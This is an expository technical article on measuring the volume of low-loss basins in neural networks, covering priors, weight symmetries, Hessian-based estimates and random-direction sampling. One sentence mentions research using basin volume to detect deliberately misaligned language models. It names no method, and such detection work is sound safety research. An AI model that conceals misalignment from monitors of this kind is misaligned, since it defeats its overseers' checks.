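Unlike its volume, a region's probability under a prior does not depend on the coordinates, provided we transform the prior density along with them. If the weights have density q(θ), the new coordinates have density q(θ)/|det J(θ)|, where J is the Jacobian of the coordinate change. The denominator cancels the stretching of the region. For example, under a standard Gaussian prior on a weight, the interval from 1 to 2 has probability 0.136 whether we integrate over the weight or its logarithm.

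Putting a standard Gaussian on the logarithm itself creates a new prior, which gives the two intervals probabilities of 0.256 and 0.0042. The first interval is now only about 60 times as probable as the second, rather than about 10^22 times. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same problem in two common ways of writing a network's layers. People often use the same Gaussian formula for both, but the weights are scaled differently, so the formula describes two different priors.

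So anyone who says that one basin is more probable than another has an answer to the question about coordinates, but has to defend the choice of prior, because the argument depends on it.

### The case for and against the initialization measure

The distribution of starting weights is the most natural prior. Whoever trained the network had to specify it, so an analyst can't adjust it afterwards to get a preferred result. It also gives every basin a finite volume and fits the volume hypothesis, since Scherlis and Belrose state both of their versions in terms of such a prior. The introductory post *Hessian and Basin volume* adds that regions too far from the origin for training to reach shouldn't count toward the volume.

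But the same post describes the choice as only "somewhat principled", and raises the question of whether the Gaussian should match the size of the weights at the start or end of training. In some runs the weights are largest in the middle of training, and then neither size seems right.

The size of the weights matters because the Gaussian density can be far lower at points farther from the origin. Consider two trained networks the size of Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18, with each weight initialized from a standard Gaussian. If one network's weights are as large overall as a typical initial draw and the other's are 10% larger, the density at the second network is lower by about 12,300 orders of magnitude. If their neighborhoods have the same ordinary volume and are small enough for the density to be nearly constant across each, their initialization measures differ by that amount. This is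 more than the 10,000 orders of magnitude that Huang and colleagues reported between the ordinary volumes of good and bad minima. A gap in initialization measure could therefore mean that one basin is wider, or only that one network's weights grew more during training.

People also choose starting distributions mainly to make training work, so some details can be unhelpful for measuring volume. Many networks start with all their biases at zero. The initialization measure, taken literally, then assigns zero volume to the set of networks with any nonzero bias, so the analyst still has to invent a width for the biases.

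Finally, a region's initialization measure is the chance that training starts there. The chance that training ends there is a different quantity, the initialization measure of the region's basin of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating this in future work, and say it would allow a precise test of the volume hypothesis. Until then, it makes sense to report the ordinary log-volume where it is finite, along with the initialization measure and the size of the weights. If two networks rank the same way by ordinary volume and by initialization measure, the ranking at least does not come from the Gaussian's penalty on large weights.

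## Handling weight symmetries that make volume infinite or multiply it

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves all its outputs the same. A continuous symmetry lets the weights move along a curve without changing the outputs, which can give a low-loss region infinite volume. Every point on the curve gives the same function, but the neighborhoods of those points can have very different sizes. A discrete symmetry produces copies of the same network at separate points in parameter space.

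### Continuous and discrete symmetries

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. We can therefore multiply all the weights into a unit (including its bias) by α and divide all the weights out of it by α without changing the network's function. Each hidden ReLU unit has its own α. The set of all equivalent weight settings is called an orbit. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) compares this freedom to gauge symmetry in physics, where many mathematical descriptions correspond to one physical state.

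Normalization layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so the weights that feed them can all grow by the same factor with no compensating change elsewhere. Attention layers, the core of today's language models, have a much larger symmetry. They use certain pairs of weight matrices only through their product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two leaves the output unchanged. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that a simple attention layer with 4d² weights has 2d² redundant directions, half the dimensions of its parameter space.

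These symmetries come from the architecture and hold for any data. A particular dataset can add more, as the unused pixels in the digit images did. If a ReLU unit is dead, meaning its input is negative on every example, its output is always zero and its outgoing weights do not matter.

The main discrete symmetry is permutation, which swaps two units in the same hidden layer along with all their weights. Flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit is also a symmetry for activation functions like tanh, where negating the input negates the output.

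### Infinite volume in a two-weight model

The simplest example is a model that multiplies its input by ab, where a and b are its two weights and the correct product is 1. Suppose we accept any product within ε of 1. For a given positive a, the acceptable values of b run from (1 − ε)/a to (1 + ε)/a, an interval of width 2ε/a. The area of the acceptable region between a = 1 and a = A is therefore

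∫₁ᴬ (2ε/a) da = 2ε log A.

With ε = 0.1, the area is 0.46 up to A = 10 and 0.92 up to A = 100, and each further factor of ten in A adds 0.46. The strip narrows too slowly for the total area to be finite.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al.) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If neither layer's weights are all zero at a minimum, the connected region around it with loss within ε of the minimum has infinite volume. The proof starts with a small cube inside this region. If the first layer has n₁ weights and the second has n₂, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α multiplies the cube's volume by α^(n₁−n₂). When n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the volume arbitrarily large. When they are equal, the volume stays the same, but a large enough α moves the rescaled cube so far that it no longer overlaps the original. Repeating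 this step gives infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of equal volume, all in the same connected region. The proof extends to deeper ReLU networks.

Dinh and colleagues conclude that this volume cannot help us judge which of these minima generalize, since it is infinite for all of them. Rescaling also changes the curvature. For the loss (ab − 1)², the curvature across the valley is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), even though both points give the same function.

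Most replies have redefined flatness so that rescaled versions of a network get the same value. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an early example. Da Silva and colleagues describe several other measures, including adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when the change allowed in each weight is proportional to the weight's size.

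Training also does not end at a random point on the orbit. The loss is constant along the orbit, so the gradient is perpendicular to it, and gradient flow never changes the difference between the squared length of a unit's incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. The same conservation law holds for u² − v² in the two-weight loss. Adam and large steps break this law. Ordinary training still seems unlikely to produce the extreme rescalings in the proof, but moderate ones are enough to cause problems.

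### How rescaling changes a star-shaped neighborhood

Restricting the basin to a star-shaped neighborhood removes the infinity in the two-weight model, but in general the volume still depends on where the anchor lies on its orbit. Take a ReLU unit with p incoming and q outgoing weights. Rescaling it by α is a linear map on parameter space, so straight lines stay straight, and every network keeps its outputs. The star-shaped neighborhood of the original network therefore maps exactly onto that of the rescaled one, whether the cost is the loss or the KL divergence. The map stretches p directions by α and shrinks q directions by α, which gives

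V(rescaled) = α^(p−q) · V(original).

Suppose the unit receives the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image and sends its output to ten classes, so p = 784 and q = 10. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2^774, or about 10^233. If the hidden layer has 128 such units, doing this to all of them multiplies the volume by about 10^29,800. Even rescaling them all by 5% changes the volume by about 2,100 orders of magnitude.

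In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko give an example in which rescaling does not change the basin's volume. They use the two-weight model, with the anchor at (b, 1/b) and the basin's edges where the product of the weights is 1 − s and 1 + s. They calculate the area of the star-shaped neighborhood exactly and find that it does not depend on b. For s = 0.2, the area is about 0.68. They take this as a sign that basin volume is more robust to rescaling than other measures of flatness, but add that it is unclear whether the result holds in higher dimensions.

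It does not hold in general. Their example has one incoming and one outgoing weight, so p − q is zero and the factor is 1 for any α. One of their networks for handwritten digits has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, which gives 200,704 weights in the first layer and 32,768 in the second, excluding biases. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's would multiply the volume of the star-shaped neighborhood by more than 10^50,000.

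With normalization layers, even the star-shaped neighborhood has infinite volume. Multiplying the weights into such a layer by any positive number doesn't change the network's outputs, so the acceptable settings form a cone that widens away from the origin, and the neighborhood contains an infinite part of it. An estimate from random directions would still be finite, because those directions almost never point into the cone. If the cone spans one degree around its axis in 1,000 dimensions, fewer than 1 in 10^1,700 random directions point into it. The measured distances grow in proportion to the weights, so the estimate depends on their scale. If all 269,722 weights of a network the size of Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 fed normalization layers, making them 10% larger would raise the estimated volume by about 11,000 orders of magnitude.

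### Unused inputs and dead units

In the digit network that Scherlis and Belrose trained, each unused pixel leaves one weight per unit in the first hidden layer free to take any value, which makes the volume infinite. Using the region's initialization measure removes the infinity, and if the starting weights are independent, each free weight contributes a factor of exactly 1. Leaving the free weights out of the volume also works. Either way, unused pixels don't affect a comparison between two networks with the same architecture and inputs, because the same weights are free in both.

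Dead units are a bigger problem because one network can have more of them than another. Suppose a unit has 512 outgoing weights, and each contributes a factor of 1/100 to the initialization measure when the unit is active. If the unit is dead, each factor becomes 1, which raises the measure by 1,024 orders of magnitude. The incoming weights change the total further, since they only have to keep the unit dead.

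Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Under the volume hypothesis, a function that needs fewer active units can have more volume for this reason, so the extra probability belongs in the estimate. With ordinary volume, a single dead unit makes the result infinite, so we can't compare two networks that each have one.

### Permuted copies

A hidden layer with 64 units has 64! (about 10^89) possible orderings. If the units use tanh, sign flips add a further factor of 2^64, or about 10^19. The resulting copies of a basin all have the same volume, because swapping coordinates or reversing their signs does not stretch parameter space. They also have the same initialization measure if the units in a layer draw their starting weights from the same distribution, symmetric around zero.

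An estimate made around one anchor covers only one copy. To get the total volume of all copies, we add log 64! to the log-volume. This term normally is the same for two networks with the same architecture, so it cancels when we compare them.

The permutation factors do not cancel exactly when some units are duplicated or dead. If k units in a layer have identical weights, swapping them gives back the same point, so a layer of H units has only H!/k! distinct copies. Swapping two dead units gives a different point in the same star-shaped neighborhood, because both units stay dead along the straight line between the two points. A layer with 64 units, 32 of them dead, therefore has about 64!/32! ≈ 10^54 separate copies, and using 64! would overcount by 35 orders of magnitude.

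Duplicated units also create a continuous symmetry. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so we can add any amount to one unit's outgoing weights and subtract it from the other's without changing the function. Correcting for the number of copies does not account for this.

Permutation counts are small compared with the volumes of large networks. The units in six hidden layers of 1,024 can be reordered within their layers in about 10^15,800 ways, while the volume of Pythia 31M runs to hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude. If two networks of similar size differ by millions of orders of magnitude, a mistake in counting permutations cannot reverse their ranking.

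### The Gaussian measure under rescaling

A Gaussian measure gives every region a finite value, but that value still depends on rescaling. For a small neighborhood, the measure is roughly the volume times the Gaussian density at the anchor, and rescaling changes both. The table shows, in orders of magnitude, how the two measures change when the unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights is rescaled, assuming the weights have sizes typical of an initial draw.

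| α | Ordinary volume | Initialization measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −233 | −112 |
| 0.9 | −35 | −3.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | +32 | −3.3 |
| 2 | +233 | −276 |

The ordinary volume keeps growing with α, while the initialization measure peaks at α = 1. Near the peak, the gain in volume and the loss in density almost cancel, so rescaling by 10% changes the initialization measure about a tenth as much as it changes the ordinary volume. Farther out, the loss in density outweighs the gain in volume. The peak is at the trained network's position only if training has left its weights the size of typical starting weights, and training can change that size.

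*Hessian and Basin volume* notes that adding a penalty on the squared weights also usually makes the volume finite, because the penalized loss eventually crosses the threshold in every direction. Along each rescaling orbit of a ReLU unit, the penalty is smallest at the one point where the incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. However, the penalty changes which networks count as low-loss.

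A commenter on the post suggests calculating the cross-section of the valley from the Hessian and multiplying it by the distance one can move along the valley floor before the network's behavior changes. This could work for valleys that connect different functions, but along a symmetry the behavior never changes, so the distance is infinite again.

### Fixing one representative per orbit

Instead of measuring the whole orbit, one can choose a single point on it to represent the function. In the two-weight model, we could require a = 1 or a = b. The models with a product between 0.9 and 1.1 then form a line segment, with length 0.2 under the first rule and about 0.14 under the second. To make the answers agree, we need the Jacobian. Write c for the product and t for the position along the orbit, with

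a = √c · e^t and b = √c · e^(−t).

The Jacobian determinant of this change of coordinates has absolute value 1, so da db = dc dt. If we measure each segment by the range of c it covers, both rules give 0.2. The volume is infinite only because t is unbounded. When a goes from 1 to A at a fixed product, t increases by log A, which is where the log A in 2ε log A came from.

In this case, equal steps in t contribute equal areas, so we can drop t. For a unit with p incoming and q outgoing weights, a step in t contributes volume proportional to e^((p−q)t). If p ≠ q, the result depends on where we cut the orbit, even with the correct Jacobian.

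We can rescale every unit until its incoming weights have length 1, or until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Each rule gives all rescaled versions of a network the same volume. We can apply either one after the measurement by adding (p − q) log α to the log-volume for each unit, where p and q are the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights and α is the factor that multiplies the incoming weights. But the two rules can rank functions differently. Suppose the length of a unit's incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights is twice as large in one network as in another. With p = 784 and q = 10, switching from the unit-length rule to the equal-length rule multiplies the ratio of the first network's volume to the second's by 2^387, or more than 10^116, for that unit alone.

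Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, use a standard form that removes all the symmetries they consider, including permutations. They find that flatness measured in this form correlates with generalization across a variety of architectures and datasets. This is good evidence that the correlation is not just a product of rescaling, though it does not determine which rule to use for volumes.

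### Normalized directions

Random-direction methods can correct for rescaling by adjusting the directions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* uses filter normalization, which multiplies each random change by the length of the weight vector of its layer or filter. Multiplying by each weight's own size instead would fail. With weights (1, 1, 0), any change to the third weight would be multiplied by zero, so moving any distance in that direction would leave the network unchanged, and the basin's volume would look enormous.

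Filter normalization in effect measures volume relative to the lengths of the weight vectors. If we multiply one layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α, these lengths change by the same factors as the neighborhood, so α cancels exactly. If we rescale only one hidden unit this way, α cancels only approximately, because the unit's outgoing weights share filters with other units' weights. With α = 2, ten output units and a wide hidden layer of similar-sized weights, the leftover factor is about 0.04 if each output unit's weights form one filter, compared with 10^233 without normalization.

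With normalization, the result is no longer an ordinary volume or a probability, and the choice of whether to normalize can change the numbers a lot. Fan and colleagues fitted a power law to how the largest distance shrinks as the training set grows. For the same kind of digit-recognition network, the exponent was −0.1835 with normalization and −0.0863 without. The network has about 235,000 weights, so for a thousandfold increase in data these exponents correspond to volume differences of roughly 129,000 and 61,000 orders of magnitude. The distance shrank in both cases, but the results varied more between runs without normalization.

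### Geometry on the quotient space

A more general approach treats each orbit as a single point in a quotient space. da Silva and colleagues use this space to define geodesic sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a certain distance of the trained network. They count only movement that leads to a different orbit, and they follow geodesics (the counterpart of straight lines on a curved space) instead of straight lines in the original weights. This covers the attention symmetry, which adaptive sharpness does not fully account for. In large vision transformers and language models, they report a stronger correlation with generalization than in any earlier work they knew of. The curvature of the geodesics was crucial to this result, since simpler approximations reduce to existing adaptive measures.

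The quotient space still needs a metric, which the symmetry does not determine. da Silva and colleagues use two, and compare the choice to choosing a preconditioner. In the two-weight model, one metric measures the distance between functions by the change in log(ab), and the other by the change in ab, up to a constant factor. Both remove the rescaling symmetry completely, but which of two sets of functions is larger can depend on the metric, just as it did with logarithmic and ordinary length for a single weight.

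Other recent measures of sharpness correct for less, or do so only approximately:

- *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reweights the curvatures in convolutional networks so that rescaling individual units has no effect.
- *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) has a measure that is exactly invariant with the true Fisher matrix. Its experiments use an estimate of the matrix, and the invariance is then only approximate, because rescaling changes the gradients that go into the estimate.
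- *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the size of the weights, since simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cautions that invariance to rescaling does not guarantee invariance to other changes that preserve the function, and treats it as desirable but not essential.

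Miyagawa proves results linking the stability of SGD to flatness on the quotient space, and that flatness to generalization. If SGD with batch size B and step size η does not on average amplify small deviations from a solution that fits the data exactly, the flatness measure (the sum of the curvatures) is at most 2B/η. Miyagawa checked this bound on a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, and it held for all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size. This experiment was very small and didn't test the link to generalization, which needs further assumptions about the data.

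Quotient methods have two further gaps for volume estimation. First, they remove only the symmetries one has specified, and usually only at regular points. For example, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, construct their quotient on a "generic regular set" of parameters. Networks with exactly duplicated units fall outside the regular set for permutations, and weights from unused pixels remain free even after the architecture's symmetries are removed. Second, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) calculates quotient curvatures for simple quadratic models, but describes numerically stable estimates for more general shallow networks as an open challenge.

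## Estimating volume from the Hessian and the number of flat directions

The cheapest estimate of a basin's volume uses only the curvatures at the trained network. It treats the loss as exactly quadratic and applies the ellipsoid formula, in which a permitted rise of c in the loss gives half-axes √(2c/λᵢ). The product of the eigenvalues λᵢ is the determinant of the Hessian H, so the log-volume is

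log V = log ωₙ + (n/2) log(2c) − ½ log det H.

The first two terms are the same for any two networks with the same architecture and the same c, so we only need their log-determinants to compare their volumes. For example, a minimum with curvatures 100 and 1 has a determinant of 100, and one with curvatures 100 and 0.01 has a determinant of 1. The ellipse around the second minimum has ten times the area of the ellipse around the first.

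### Computing the determinant

For a small network, one can calculate H, find its eigenvalues and add up their logarithms. But H has n² entries, and for a network the size of Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18, H would take up about 290 gigabytes. *Hessian and Basin volume* describes H as unwieldy above roughly 10,000 weights and recommends stochastic Lanczos quadrature for larger networks. This method never stores H, but repeatedly multiplies it by random vectors, which automatic differentiation can do with little compute, and uses the results to approximate how the eigenvalues are distributed.

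The trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is much easier to estimate, because the average curvature along random directions is the trace divided by n. But the trace depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, while the volume depends just as much on the small ones. In the example above, the traces are 101 and 100.01, so they differ by only 1% even though the areas differ tenfold. The same post argues that most published measures of flatness and volume in effect track the trace.

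A single zero eigenvalue makes the estimated volume infinite, and trained networks have many, partly because of their symmetries. Errors in very small eigenvalues also distort the estimate. If a method returns 10^(−9) for an eigenvalue that is really 10^(−7), the corresponding half-axis will be ten times too long, and 1,000 such errors add 1,000 orders of magnitude to the volume.

Some eigenvalues can be negative if training stopped short of a minimum, and a direction with negative curvature has no half-axis. If the loss is the KL divergence from the anchor, no eigenvalues are negative, because the anchor is always an exact minimum of that loss, but some can still be zero.

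### Keeping only the largest eigenvalues

One repair is to ignore all but the k largest eigenvalues. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, used

V(k) = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λₖ

as a measure of inverse volume, so a larger V(k) means a smaller basin. They calculated it for dozens of small image networks with 3,781 weights, each trained on 512 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or house numbers (SVHN). To get networks that generalize badly, they gave the remaining training images wrong labels and added them to the loss, much as Huang and colleagues later did with poisoning. By varying the size and weight of this extra set, they got a wide range of test accuracies, all with about 100% training accuracy.

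The networks that generalized badly had much larger top eigenvalues. Wu, Zhu and E also trained a ResNet-32, with about half a million weights, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Finding its eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the Frobenius norm of H, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The minima that generalized well again had lower norms. Squaring gives the largest eigenvalues even more weight than they have in the trace, so this second result is only weak evidence about volume.

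Wu, Zhu and E wanted to compare basins of attraction, and reasoned that a large basin usually has a flat valley at its center. But a minimum can become sharper without its basin shrinking. Multiplying the double-well loss (x² − 1)² by 100 raises the curvature at x = 1 from 8 to 800, but under gradient flow the basin of attraction is still all the positive numbers. Their experiments are good evidence that bad minima are sharper in their sharpest directions, and weaker evidence about the size of the basins around good and bad minima. They called the Hessian measure "only a rough estimate", and found that V(k) could hardly distinguish minima that generalize equally well.

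Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, applied the same index to networks that solve the Poisson equation. The index and pictures of the landscape often gave inconsistent results. They also pointed out that the index assumes a smooth, convex loss around the minimum, and that the neighborhood where this holds could be very small.

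Another question is how to treat the directions beyond k. A commenter on *Hessian and Basin volume* suggested dropping every zero eigenvalue and multiplying the rest. The objection in the replies was that this gives an infinitely long direction a size of 1. What counts as 1 depends on the units. If one network has ten more flat directions than another, measuring all the weights in units a tenth as large changes the ratio of their volumes by ten orders of magnitude. Using the same k for both networks avoids this, but assumes that the remaining directions contribute equally to both volumes.

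### Adding a constant

*Hessian and Basin volume* instead adds a constant ε to every eigenvalue, as Sun and Nielsen did with the Fisher matrix, and uses det(H + εI). The constant has two parts. One is the strength of any penalty on squared weights, which adds real curvature to the loss. The other is k/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights and k is now a number around 1. This second part is there so that a flat direction counts only about as far as the starting distribution reaches.

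Adding a constant ε to the Hessian's eigenvalues barely changes those far above ε, while those far below it all become roughly ε. It therefore acts as a soft cutoff between curved and flat directions.

The post suggests k = 1 for a crude model. With no penalty on the weights, a perfectly flat direction then has a half-axis of σ√(2c), which is 0.14σ at a threshold of c = 0.01. Making the half-axis equal to σ would require k = 2c = 0.02. If one network has 1,000 flat directions where another is strongly curved, changing k from 1 to 0.02 raises the ratio of the first network's volume to the second's by about 850 orders of magnitude. The threshold cancels when we compare two basins with the same ε, but the sensible value of ε still depends on the threshold.

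### Counting flat directions

We can also count the flat directions instead of estimating lengths. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* explains how to do this for a network with n weights, one output and m training examples, where m is smaller than n. For each example xᵢ, let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output f(θ, xᵢ) with respect to the weights θ. A small step perpendicular to gᵢ leaves that output unchanged to first order. Let G be the matrix whose columns are the gᵢ. Its rank is the number of linearly independent gradients, so there are n − rank(G) independent directions perpendicular to all of them.

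The Hessian gives the same count. If the loss is the sum of squared errors, differentiating it twice gives

H = 2 Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + 2 Σᵢ (f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(θ, xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct output. When the network fits every example exactly, the second sum is zero and H = 2GGᵀ. This matrix has the same rank as G, which is at most m. A network with 1,000 weights that exactly fits 100 examples therefore has at least 900 flat directions, and more if some of the gradients are linearly dependent.

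*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* gives the example of the model f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights is (1, x, cos x). With training inputs 0, π and 2π, the three gradients are independent and no direction is flat. With inputs 0, 2π and 4π, the cosine is always 1, so raising θ₀ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount changes none of the three outputs. The matrix of gradients has rank 2, and one direction is flat. In the post's terms, the model has fewer independent features than weights on these data.

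A network can also create dependent gradients by discarding information. Suppose a group of inputs produces identical activations at some layer. Their gradients are then the same for the weights after that layer and can differ only for the p weights before it. These gradients therefore span at most p + 1 dimensions, however many inputs the group contains.

With other losses, H also depends on the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, as commenters on both posts pointed out. For a two-class network that assigns probability p to the correct class, this factor is p(1 − p). It falls about a hundredfold as p goes from 0.99 to 0.9999, so with the same output gradients every half-axis becomes about ten times longer. A very confident classifier can therefore have many near-zero eigenvalues that the rank of G does not explain. Wu, Zhu and E's small network had 3,781 weights and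 5,120 output gradients (512 examples with ten outputs each), so the counting argument does not guarantee any flat directions. Most of the eigenvalues they found were still close to zero.

The number of flat directions matters most at low thresholds. If the basin has a fixed length along each flat direction, its volume is proportional to c^(r/2), where c is the threshold and r is the rank of the Hessian. For two networks with ranks of 1,000 and 1,100, every hundredfold reduction in the threshold raises the ratio of the first volume to the second by 100 orders of magnitude. At any particular threshold, however, the basin's widths along the curved directions can affect the comparison more than the number of flat directions does. If the first network's basin is 30% narrower along each of its 1,000 curved directions, its volume is smaller by 155 orders of magnitude.

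*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes early experiments, with about 20 weights and four examples, in which the dimension of the set of solutions (the number of flat directions) did not predict well which solution training would find. In later tests on very small datasets, networks with more spare weights were less likely to end at solutions with extra flat directions. The post's tentative explanation is that less flat basins become more available as the number of weights grows.

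### How the count depends on the cutoff

Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so counting flat directions requires a cutoff below which an eigenvalue is treated as zero. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) set the cutoff at a fraction of the largest eigenvalue and choose that fraction separately for each experiment, between 10^(−7) and 10^(−3). One of their networks has 4,611 weights and stores three bits of memory. Its Hessian eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap that would make one cutoff the obvious choice.

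They also report a participation ratio of about 23 for networks of this kind. This ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It would equal 23 if 23 eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero. It needs no cutoff, but like the trace, it mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues.

To see how much the cutoff can matter, suppose 4,611 eigenvalues were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 10^(−9). This is simpler than the measured spectrum, which falls faster at first.

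| Cutoff | Curved directions | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 1,537 | 3,074 |
| 10^(−5) | 2,562 | 2,049 |
| 10^(−7) | 3,586 | 1,025 |

The choice of cutoff can also reverse a comparison. Suppose network A has 100 curvatures of 1 and 900 of 10^(−6), while network B has 300 curvatures of 1 and 700 of 10^(−12). With a cutoff of 10^(−3), A has more flat directions, 900 against 700. With a cutoff of 10^(−9), A has none and B still has 700. The volume estimated from the determinant is 1,500 orders of magnitude larger for B, but with a loss threshold of 0.01, this estimate assumes that the loss stays quadratic along B's flattest directions for a distance of more than 100,000.

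### Where counting fails

The Hessian can give the wrong volume when a direction is flat only to second order. For example, the loss x² + y⁴ has its minimum at (0, 0), where the curvatures are 2 and 0. An estimate based on the Hessian therefore treats the low-loss region as unlimited in the y direction. But the region where the loss is at most c extends only to ±c^(1/2) along the x axis and ±c^(1/4) along the y axis, so its area is proportional to c^(1/2) · c^(1/4) = c^(3/4). The constant of proportionality is about 3.50.

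Neither adding a constant to the curvatures nor counting flat directions gives the right rate. The table compares the true area with the area of the ellipse we get by adding 0.01 to both curvatures, and with the area of a rectangle that has the correct width in x and extends from −1 to 1 in y.

| Threshold | True area | Constant added | Flat direction of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 0.111 | 0.443 | 0.4 |
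| 10^(−4) | 0.0035 | 0.0044 | 0.04 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.00011 | 0.000044 | 0.004 |

When the threshold falls by a factor of 100, the true area falls by a factor of about 32, the ellipse's area by 100 and the rectangle's by 10. The ellipse is too large at the first threshold and too small at the last, so multiplying its area by a single constant cannot correct it at both.

The rank argument does not rule this out. If x and y² are two outputs whose correct values are both zero, their gradients at the minimum are (1, 0) and (0, 0). The rank is then 1 and one direction is flat, but the only exact solution is the point (0, 0). *[Short version] Information Loss --> Basin flatness* accordingly gives n − rank(G) only as an upper limit on the dimension of the set of networks with identical outputs.

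The volume of a low-loss region generally shrinks roughly as a power of the loss threshold. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, calls the exponent the learning coefficient. A commenter on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* says the coefficient is 1/(2k) for the loss w^(2k), so it is ½ for x² and ¼ for y⁴. The commenter also points out that you can't use second derivatives to tell apart values of k above 1.

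Fourth powers also appear when a valley bends. For the two-weight loss (uv − 1)², the flat direction at (1, 1) is the one in which u rises as v falls. After a straight step of length t in that direction, the loss is t⁴/4, because the valley has curved away from the line. The area of the star-shaped neighborhood therefore shrinks roughly as c^(3/4), even though the valley is infinitely long.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues designed their method to handle such bends. They take a small step along the flat directions, restore the original outputs with a few steps of gradient descent, and recompute the Hessian when the error grows too large. This moved a 64-unit memory network to a point where they could remove 53 of its units and keep 100% accuracy. The Hessian at the starting point describes only the first part of such a path. Even along a straight line, finding the region's true edge requires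 evaluating the loss farther out.

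## Estimating volume from loss along random directions

One can also estimate a basin's volume by moving in a straight line from the trained network until the loss gets too high, recording the distance, and repeating this in many random directions. Huang and colleagues estimated their volumes this way. The method needs no derivatives and can find the basin's edge even in directions with zero curvature. For the loss x² + y⁴, it converges to the true area, while the Hessian-based ellipsoid formula gives an infinite one.

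In spaces with thousands of dimensions, however, nearly every run gives a volume that is far too small.

### The procedure and its formula

To measure the star-shaped neighborhood of an anchor in n dimensions:

1. Draw n independent numbers from a standard Gaussian and divide them by the length of the vector they form. The resulting unit vector u is equally likely to point in any direction.
2. Move from the anchor along u and find the distance r(u) at which the loss first reaches the threshold.
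3. Repeat this for k directions.
4. Average the k values of rⁿ and multiply the result by ωₙ, the volume of the unit ball.

The formula comes from writing the volume in polar coordinates. Each direction contributes the integral of ρ^(n−1) from 0 to r(u), which is r(u)ⁿ/n, so

V = (1/n) ∫ r(u)ⁿ du,

where the integral runs over the unit sphere. For the unit ball, r is 1 everywhere and V is ωₙ, so the sphere's surface area must be nωₙ. Dividing by this area turns the integral into an average over directions:

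V = ωₙ · E[r(u)ⁿ].

Suppose a region in the plane extends to distance 1 in half of all directions and to distance 3 in the other half. Its two half-disks have a total area of π/2 + 9π/2 = 5π. The formula gives π times the average of the squared distances, 1 and 9, which is also 5π. Averaging the distances before squaring would give only 4π.

Since ωₙrⁿ has an expected value of V for a single random direction, so does its average over k directions. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any k and any star-shaped neighborhood with finite volume. But an unbiased estimate can still be too small in almost every run, if a few extremely rare runs give estimates large enough to raise the mean over runs to the true value.

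The averaging has to use logarithms. For a network with a million weights and three measured distances of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the values of rⁿ are 1, 10^4321 and 10^8600. We factor out the largest, which leaves a sum of 1 and two ratios that are practically zero, and divide by three. The average is about 10^8599.7.

### Threshold, search precision and cost

Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions for each network, and the experiments in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* mostly used 500. EleutherAI, the research group that published Scherlis and Belrose's method, later used only 25 directions when it tried to use volume to detect deliberately misaligned language models. Those experiments used 100 iterations and a KL threshold of 0.01 nats.

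The choice of threshold can matter more than the number of directions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* fitted a power law between the largest distance and the size of the training set. For a digit-recognition network, using 50 directions instead of 500 changed the exponent from −0.1835 to −0.1892, while lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed it to −0.2647. At very low thresholds, some networks can hardly reach the required loss, and their measured volumes become noisy.

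The distance also has to be precise, because a relative error of δ in every r changes the natural logarithm of the volume by about nδ. Each measurement in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* took 50,000 forward passes over the dataset, or 100 per direction. If these 100 points form an even grid and the edge lies near the 50th, moving the edge by one point changes r by 2%. In a network with 235,000 weights, a 2% change in every r changes the volume by about 2,000 orders of magnitude. Some of the networks trained from different random seeds had identical estimated volumes, probably because the resolution was too low, according to the paper.

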